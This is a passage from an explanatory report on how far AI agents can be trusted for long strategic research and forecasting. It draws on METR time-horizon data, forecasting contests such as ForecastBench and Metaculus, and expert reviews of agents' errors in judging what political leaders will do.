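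The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

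At 80 percent success the horizon is much shorter. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), less than a fifth of the 137-minute horizon at 50 percent. That gap also shows that simple compounding doesn't describe these agents well. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80 percent horizon would have been 137 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 44 minutes. The real figure was lower because GPT-5 failed more short tasks than it would have at a constant rate. A client who acts on a single run would want the 99 percent horizon, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

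The longest time horizon estimates are also the least certain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite at the time had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would hardly change.

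Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons don't mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

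### From software to strategy

An agent with a time horizon of a working week can't necessarily do a week of strategic analysis. METR measures horizons mostly on self-contained tasks with a clear goal that software can check. The agent can often run its own tests, which raises the share of errors it repairs. Developers can also train models on millions of similar tasks, because a program can score the attempts. Nobody can score an explanation of a ministry's motives that way, and a forecast may take a year to resolve.

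METR's own results support this caution. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgement is improving too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to estimate how fast the gap is closing.

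Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, which is close to what a strategic client buys. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

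Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap between agents' horizons on software and on real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside the two companies. At 80 percent success, he puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. These ratios are much less certain than they look, because Naam, an author and investor, inferred the longer horizons from an index of general capability and not from METR's tests, and because some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even if he overstates the gap tenfold, an agent's horizon on software would still be about three or four times its horizon on real work.

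### Lost details and early errors

In long runs, an agent can lose information it once had or keep basing its analysis on something false, and a short test can miss both problems.

Information often disappears at a hand-off, where one agent passes a summary to another or replaces its own notes with a shorter version. To measure how much this affects advice, a researcher could give an agent the full documents on 100 minerals and record whether it advises buying a stockpile of each. The researcher would then repeat the exercise twice, once with the same documents and once with AI summaries of them. If the advice changes for 10 minerals with the same documents and for 25 with the summaries, about 15 of the changes come from the hand-off. Without the repeat using the same documents, the researcher would attribute all 25 to the summaries. The experiment measures only whether the advice changed.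 A summary that leaves out irrelevant material might even improve the advice, but the researcher would need the right answers or the later outcomes to tell.

Agents can also skip part of the question. Zhan and colleagues divided each user's request into separate requirements and checked which ones the agent's steps addressed. The five agents missed between 4 and 28 percent of the requirements, with OpenAI's agent missing the fewest and Salesforce's the most. A reader can easily overlook these gaps, since a report on export restrictions looks complete even if the agent never investigated the twelve-month limit.

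On tasks the researchers made deliberately difficult, six agents invented or misattributed 22 to 32 percent of their claims, but only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of their planned steps built on an earlier false claim.

Most false claims therefore don't seem to shape later steps. But even a low rate can affect many runs. If errors are independent, a run with 100 planned steps has an 18 percent chance of at least one step shaped by a false claim when the rate is 0.2 percent, and an 84 percent chance when it is 1.8 percent. The count also can't include steps that an agent never takes. An agent that wrongly believes the country banned exports ten years ago has no reason to check, so the search never appears in the plan.

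These errors probably matter most for conclusions that draw on the whole run. Consistent with this, Kosmos's synthesis statements were less accurate than its individual findings, and citation support declined when agents searched longer.

### What several runs can repair

One remedy is to combine several runs, but this can take many runs when their results vary widely. In the earlier example, five runs gave the manufacturer probabilities of 10, 20, 35, 40 and 60 percent for new export restrictions. Their average is 33 percent, which is 8 percentage points above the 25 percent threshold for buying the stockpile. The standard error of that average is about 9 points, slightly more than the gap. With the same average and spread, the manufacturer would need about 23 runs for the gap to be twice the standard error.

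Averaging removes the differences between runs but leaves the errors they share. If every run finds the same misleading article and raises its estimate by 15 points because of it, the average of 23 runs will be near 33 percent instead of 18 percent. The manufacturer would then buy a stockpile it doesn't need, and would be more confident in that decision than after a single run.

Taking a majority vote across runs makes a yes-or-no conclusion more reliable only when a single run is more often right than wrong. With five independent runs, the majority is right 84 percent of the time if each run has a 70 percent chance of being right, but only 32 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance.

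METR's data suggest that a majority vote across runs would leave many failures uncorrected. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks. Voting could raise its success rate from about half to two-thirds at most, and only if the majority was right on every task with mixed results.

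Explanations are harder to combine than numbers, because "wants processing plants" and "wants revenue" can't be averaged. But if three runs give one motive and two give the other, the manufacturer learns that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which might not be apparent from a single confident report. Agreement is weaker evidence, since five runs of one model share its training and often its sources. The manufacturer would learn more by varying the runs, for example by rewording the question, searching in another language or using a model from another company. But if the decree is available only in one faulty translation, every run will still contain the same mistake.

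## How accurate are agents' forecasts?

Forecasts can be scored more reliably than any other part of a strategic report, because events eventually show which were right. Public contests have scored AI systems on thousands of questions, some of them against highly skilled people, and the latest results show no clear difference between the best AI systems and the best people. But most of those questions resolved within months, and many already had a price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The manufacturer's question about export restrictions, by contrast, runs for a year and has no prediction market.

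### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One of the most successful scaffolds belongs to the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works. On the mineral question, it would go roughly like this:

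1. The system writes sub-questions, such as whether the ministry has drafted a decree, and search queries to answer them.
2. It retrieves recent material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models each estimate the probability of restrictions and give their reasons.
4. Another model examines that reasoning and produces the final forecast.

A simpler design can also do well. According to the institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts.

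Developers combine estimates in different ways. The manufacturer's five runs gave 10, 20, 35, 40 and 60 percent, with an average of 33 percent and a median of 35. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives 30 percent here. The result is lower because the step from 10 to 20 percent is larger on this scale than the step from 40 to 50, so the 10 percent estimate pulls the average down more.

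Many developers add a last step, recalibration, which corrects a bias in the agent's past forecasts. Suppose the agent has been too timid, so that events it put at 30 percent happened less often than that and events it put at 70 percent happened more often. The software can then push each new forecast away from 50 percent. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past results:

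new log odds = a × old log odds + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the 30 percent forecast becomes 22 percent. That is below the 25 percent threshold for buying the stockpile, so the advice changes from buying to not buying without any new evidence about the mineral. The correction is justified only if the agent's forecasts on questions like this one are also too close to 50 percent.

Murphy measured how much each part of his own agent contributes by removing or changing one part at a time. He used 400 questions whose outcomes were already known and tried to block every page that would have revealed the answer. He scored the results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50 percent every time scores 50. Removing web search lowered the agent's score by 4.6 points. Running all the searches at once, so that no search could build on an earlier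 one, lowered it by 3.8. The score fell by 3.0 when the agent no longer kept a running summary of its evidence and current probability, and by 1.2 when it made one run instead of five.

Good research therefore seems to matter more than averaging forecasts, though almost all successful systems do average them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86 percent of the winning bots in one autumn 2025 contest combined several forecasts. Recalibration made no detectable difference to Murphy's agent, but it improved the Brier scores of an earlier group of bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

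### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from economic, financial, conflict and Wikipedia data. One example is whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half are market questions, taken from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty.

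In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system, the top AI entry, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41 percent of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

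Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while looking up numbers and working out base rates helps with dataset questions. In a provisional ranking that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

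The main weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts are old. About 40 superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute acknowledges that the statistical method it uses to compare the two groups becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. When Alexander wrote about AI forecasting again on 19 November, he still relied on the July announcement.

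Published scores are hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) attributes the fall to the scale, which shifts as new questions enter the pool. A client who compared a vendor's August score with the human score from April would be misled.

### Bots against professionals

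The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a group of AI bots answer the same questions over the same months. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

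The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Suppose the bots give a new export quota a 60 percent chance and the Pros give it 75 percent. If the quota is imposed, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. If it isn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +47. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

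Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give the whole series:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

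On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance, the bots typically gave it about 41 percent. At −0.26, the bots would typically give it 49.9 percent. In the summer contest, whose results Metaculus published on 1 December, the Pros' lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and so was the bots' improvement since spring (p = 0.784). The bots' large improvement came between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, after four contests with no clear trend.

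The confidence interval for spring was also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, with about the same number of questions. The two teams must have disagreed less on individual questions. The bots may have learned to forecast more like the Pros, or the spring questions may have been easier.

The individual rankings favour people more than the team result does. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did. These rankings are noisier, but they better reflect the situation of a client who buys forecasts from one vendor. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because it took the median of many mediocre forecasts.

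Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the parity claim comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It would lose customers if AI forecasts were as good and much cheaper, so its objections need checking, but several are valid.

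Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the announcement, objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with human forecasts that were two years old. That is true of ForecastBench, but not of the Metaculus contests, where the Pros are current and answer the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment cited those contests in its favour because the Pros had been winning by a large margin. Metaculus didn't publish the spring contest's near-tie until September, and the summer result was even closer. The age of the human forecasts therefore can't fully explain the apparent parity.

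Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and little time. About eight of them answered each question, whereas Good Judgment assigns at least 16 to even a small client order, and they can revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company points to randomised experiments in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. The Metaculus contests don't show whether AI systems can match such teams, because the Pro "team" is also a combination of individual forecasts. AI systems may have matched good forecasters without matching a group of them who discuss the questions. But such a group costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, by Alexander's estimate, so many clients would never have hired one.

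The most important objection for the manufacturer is that the questions in these tests hardly resemble one about a ministry's plans. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, and those that have resolved so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment cites two of the market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on statistics. Metaculus uses a wider range of formats, but its questions also resolve within months, and typical ones ask how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date.

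An unattended agent also has to turn a question like "will they restrict exports?" into a precise forecast question. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous criteria for deciding the outcome. The contests don't test for this weakness because the organisers supply the questions. Even an accurate forecast may answer a slightly different question from the client's.

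### Copying the market

Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may simply be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, and it showed the superforecasters one too. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

Dominus tested this objection in August 2026 by calculating what a forecaster would score by copying the price it was shown. That price is ten days old when the forecasts are due, so the table also includes the price on the due date:

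| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models scored nearly 17 points higher when they were shown the market price, but they would have scored higher still if they had submitted that price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the price would have. Cassi did better, so copying alone can't explain its result. Its system may still start from the price and adjust it, as some of the superforecasters did. One of them wrote that the current market price of 36 percent was "about right".

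In a stricter test, Dominus checked whether each of 527 entries differed significantly from the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the entrants were shown, but the scores in this test appear to use the price from the due date, which is more accurate and so harder to beat.

Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to passing. Each would pass if tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus considers separate tests fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high rank on market questions, so Cassi's p-value probably overstates the evidence.

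A forecast that is less accurate than the market can still contain information the market has missed. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much better the price and a model's forecast together predict outcomes than the price alone. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding the model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1 percent in relative terms, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9 percent, though this figure comes from 23 people in one round. Most of the AI forecasts came from models that ForecastBench runs itself with standard prompts. Outside entries with research tools did slightly better, but Vaticinus considers that result fragile.

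Two tests of research agents are more encouraging. On the market questions in Murphy's study, the price alone scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, while his agent scored 77.1 without seeing the price and 84.2 with it. These scores aren't adjusted for question difficulty, so they can't be compared with those in the table. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the same pattern on heavily traded markets, where its agent did worse than the market but the two combined did better than the market alone. A good agent can therefore find some information that the price doesn't reflect, although its own forecast is usually less accurate.

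The Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's summary of the test, the AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment emphasises the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. The superforecasters had put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90. But one meeting is little evidence of who forecasts better. A forecast of 92 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, almost as good as the superforecasters' perfect score of 0, and if the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible.

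### What a matching forecast is worth

An agent that reproduces market prices can earn a good accuracy score and still be useless to a client who can look up the price. Suppose the market price implied a 35 percent chance of restrictions on the mineral. The manufacturer would already know from the price to buy the stockpile, so an agent's forecast of 35 percent wouldn't change its decision.

The agent's forecast is valuable if it differs from the market price, is more accurate and leads to a different decision. If the agent's forecast is 15 percent and that is correct, the expected loss without a stockpile is 0.15 × $4 million = $0.6 million. The stockpile costs $1 million, so the manufacturer saves $0.4 million on average by not buying it. When an agent disagrees with a market, the manufacturer should check what information the agent used that the traders lacked. The agent may have drawn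 on a draft decree in a language that few traders understand, or it may have relied on a false report. De Neufville argues that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so.

Market prices aren't always right either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

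### Questions without a market

Most strategic questions have no market, so an agent usually has no price to use. The best evidence of its accuracy therefore comes from the Metaculus contests, where the Pros' forecasts were hidden, and from agents that didn't see the market price. On market questions, Murphy's agent scored 77.1 without the price, while the same model scored 67.8 when it had no search or other tools and answered from memory. A client should therefore check that the agent did research.

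Even 77.1 is probably too optimistic for the mineral report. People tend to open markets on events that the news covers, but very little information is available about the ministry's plans. Many market questions are also easy. Half of those on ForecastBench had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so their outcomes were already nearly settled.

Prediction markets are especially rare for conditional questions, such as whether a country would ban exports if the European Union imposed a tariff. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind top superforecasters.

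A correct conditional forecast also may not show what causes what. Suppose export bans are more common after European tariffs. The tariffs might provoke the bans, or a worsening trade dispute might produce both. In the second case, persuading the EU to drop its tariff wouldn't protect the manufacturer. Nobody can rerun history to find out which is true, so the institute is testing AI systems on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

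### Questions that run for years

ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but the long ones haven't resolved. Results for human forecasters suggest that skill on short questions may not carry over to long ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Matching superforecasters might therefore mean less on a three-year question than on a three-month one.

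AI systems also change faster than long-range questions resolve. An agent with a measured record on three-year forecasts would be at least three years old, and the vendor would have replaced its model several times by then. Developers can test a new agent on past events instead, but only if it can't see anything published after the date it is forecasting from. Murphy's agent scored 14 points higher on market questions when it could see later pages and the current market price, so a vendor's test on past events is weak evidence unless the vendor explains how it prevented such leaks.

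The manufacturer could supplement its twelve-month question with questions that resolve sooner, such as whether the ministry will publish a draft decree within 60 days. The answers would show early whether the agent understands this ministry, although a few of them wouldn't be enough to establish its calibration.

### Rare events

Accuracy scores are least informative about rare events. Suppose a complete loss of supply would cost the manufacturer $100 million, and insurance against it costs $3 million a year. The insurance pays off on average if the annual probability of a loss is above 3 percent. If the true probability is 2 percent, an agent that forecasts 2 percent and one that forecasts 5 percent give opposite advice, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.0009 on average. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 350 independent questions of this kind, and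 no contest has scored an agent on that many.

A single miss is also weak evidence of poor calibration. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Alexander lists this among their failures, but his stronger evidence is that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, whereas well-calibrated forecasters would sometimes overestimate it.

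For a rare event, the manufacturer should ask the agent which past cases it used to estimate the base rate, and check whether the decision would change if the probability were two or three times as high. The insurance is worth its price if the probability is 5 percent but not if it is 2 percent, and the manufacturer can't currently use any agent's forecasting record to decide which estimate to believe.

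## How well do agents judge what leaders will do and what a client should do?

Forecasting contests measure how accurate agents are but give little evidence of why a forecast goes wrong. On the mineral question, an agent has to judge whether a minister who threatens a ban means it, what the government would gain from the ban, and who has to approve the decree. It then has to use those judgements to advise the client about the stockpile.

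### Forecasting from a frozen web

The most detailed evidence on such judgements comes from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts and so benefits if its own system beats general-purpose agents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. The questions cover subjects such as regulation, US politics, markets, diplomacy and court cases.

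The researchers saved an average of about 10,100 web pages for each question. Agents search this store instead of the live web, so they can't find a later page that reveals the outcome. The tested models' training data also ends before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose data runs to January 2026, appeared to have information that nobody could have had in October.

The store also helps reviewers guard against hindsight, since the signs that a strike wouldn't happen can look obvious once it hasn't. They can see which pages the agent opened and what another forecaster with access to the same store concluded without knowing the outcome.

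The researchers tested four agents twice. In one test the agents did their own research. In the other they couldn't search, and all four received the same research summaries from an earlier study. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Agent | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
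| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For comparison, the published breakdown of these scores implies that using the overall share of yes outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.20. When it did its own research, Grok was the best calibrated of the four but the least accurate, because it was the worst at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

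Opus 4.6 lost its lead when it had to work from the supplied summaries, so its advantage seems to come from finding better information. Gemini was better at weighing a fixed set of evidence. A manufacturer that already has a file of decrees and trade data might therefore do better with a different agent than a manufacturer that has only a question.

### A forecaster that looks for its own mistakes

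Liptay and colleagues then built a stronger forecaster. It averages several runs, uses forecasts on related questions, considers a longer-range version of the question first, recalibrates the result and corrects for biases in the written reasoning. On the 1,367 questions all the systems completed, this forecaster scored 0.119. Opus 4.6 alone scored 0.130, and a plain average of four agents scored 0.125, so averaging alone gave a little under half of the improvement.

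The gap of 0.011 is large enough that it could affect a client's decision. An agent whose forecasts are all 10 percentage points away from the true probabilities loses 0.01 on average, and the manufacturer's 35 percent forecast is only 10 points above its 25 percent threshold for buying. However, the researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted the combined forecaster too closely to these questions.

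To find out what the combined forecaster did differently, the researchers had a model rank ten elements of good forecasting by how prominent each was in a written explanation. The pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why, was among the top three in 37.8 percent of the combined forecaster's explanations, compared with 9.5 percent for Opus 4.6, 6.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.3 percent for Gemini. Considering other perspectives was among the top three in 20.3 percent of its explanations, compared with 5.1 percent or less for each single agent.

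Part of this difference may be due to presentation. The researchers gave the combined forecaster a fixed structure for its explanations but gave the others none. The single agents also wrote so much about their searches that information-gathering took one of the three places in 84 to 97 percent of their explanations, which left less room for anything else. The researchers also didn't test the same forecaster with and without a pre-mortem, so it isn't clear how much the habit improves accuracy.

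### Twenty-four errors of judgement

Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 forecasts by Opus 4.6, the best single agent. These covered the roughly 5 percent of questions on which it scored worst and a similar number on which it fell furthest behind the combined forecaster. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them and considered most of the forecasts good. Even a perfect forecaster gets some very bad scores, because events with a 20 percent chance happen about one time in five.

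The errors were of five kinds, shown here with examples from the mineral question:

- The agent shows that an extreme outcome is unlikely and then marks down a milder one too. A total ban would be ruinous, so it also gives a quota a low probability.
- It keeps to a base rate after something has disrupted the process behind it, such as a change of government.
- It reasons its way to a good forecast and then retreats to a more cautious number.
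- It misjudges whether a leader will follow through on a stated position.
- It misunderstands what a leader stands to gain or lose.

Liptay and colleagues say the agent's dominant failures were misjudging leaders and institutions, but they don't give a count for each kind of failure, and their questions lean towards politics and policy. To exclude flukes, they reran the agent and kept only the errors it made both times.

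Twenty-four errors in 1,417 questions is less than 2 percent, but that figure is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the forecasts that turned out well, and some of those may have been right for bad reasons. The review also isn't entirely free of hindsight, since the outcomes determined which forecasts the experts saw.

### A threat taken literally

One of the errors was on the question of whether ASUU, the union of Nigeria's university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week "warning strike" had begun on 13 October, two days too early to count. The agent at first thought this strike had settled the question, then rechecked the dates and corrected itself.

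The agent gave a new strike a 72 percent chance. The union had announced an ultimatum, then a warning strike, then an indefinite strike, and its president had declared that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would first meet to decide when an indefinite strike should begin. The agent noted the planned meeting during its research but gave it no weight in its final reasoning.

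The combined forecaster put the chance of a qualifying strike at 30 percent. Its reasons were that talks had brought progress on five of the union's seven demands, and that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. A labour federation had also set its own four-week ultimatum, which let the union wait without losing face, and universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October. On 23 December it signed an agreement that included a 40 percent pay rise, and no qualifying strike took place.

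How much the agent relied on the threat is stronger evidence against it than the outcome, because one outcome can't prove that 30 percent was the right number. Unions threaten strikes both when they mean to strike and when they want a better offer. By Bayes' rule, the threat alone would justify moving from 30 to 72 percent only if unions that will strike were six times as likely to make it as unions that will settle. If 95 percent of unions that will strike make such threats, and 80 percent of unions that will settle also make them, the forecast should rise only to 34 percent.

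To judge whether a mining minister will carry out a vow to ban exports, the agent should look for a step that would be expensive for a bluffing government, such as cancelling its own contracts with foreign buyers.

### A motive the agent didn't look for

In another case the agent's forecast was too low. It gave a 30 percent chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025, because the house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on the bill and never held one. The combined forecaster gave 70 percent. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and its government wanted an achievement to show there. The house passed the bill on 29 October, 12 days before the summit opened.

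The agent failed at research in its first run. It made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, none of which mentioned the summit or the climate. It also gave a lot of weight to industry complaints from 11 September, although it had read about a 24 September deal meant to resolve them. When the researchers ran it again, it found the summit but still forecast only 35 percent, which was a failure of judgement.

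A repeat run would not have alerted a client to either case, since the second forecast of the Nigerian strike was 75 percent. The researchers also ran the agent eight times on each of 200 questions that were difficult for an earlier Gemini system. On 38 percent of the questions, some runs gave forecasts above 50 percent and others gave forecasts below it. The standard deviation between runs averaged only 8 percentage points, so many of these forecasts were probably close to 50 percent.

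On another 45 percent of the questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side, so averaging them could not have produced a forecast on the right side. Liptay and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses came from poor forecasting, how many from lacking a crucial page, and how many were sensible forecasts of events that happened to go the other way.

### Following a war as it unfolds

Agents may also have to judge leaders during a crisis that changes daily. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the early stages of the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models news articles published before each one. The models, which couldn't search for more, answered 42 questions whose outcomes the researchers could check at least a week later.

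| Theme | Example of a question | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Will gas prices rise significantly after Qatar halts production? | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 13 | 0.74 |
| Widening of the war | Will the United Kingdom become directly involved? | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals | Will Iran reduce its attacks on Gulf states after apologising? | 7 | 0.67 |

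The score is 1 minus the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The overall average of 0.72 therefore means that forecasts missed by an average of 28 percentage points, while answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.50. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.58 on average, and a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.70. Li and colleagues warn against treating the study as a benchmark. The economic questions may also have been easier, since one was whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile.

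The written answers are more informative than the scores. Before the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the US had sent so many forces that it could no longer withdraw them without losing credibility. Models also noted that insurers could close the Strait of Hormuz to shipping by cancelling policies, even if Iran didn't physically block it. They noted too that NATO was unlikely to join as an alliance because it acts by consensus.

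The models were weaker when political signals conflicted. On 27 February, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks between the US and Iran, and read the military build-up mainly as a way to gain leverage. The strikes began the next day. Gemini also rated Britain much more likely to join the war than Claude or GPT-5.4 did, because opposition politicians were demanding it, even though Britain had stayed out of the first strikes.

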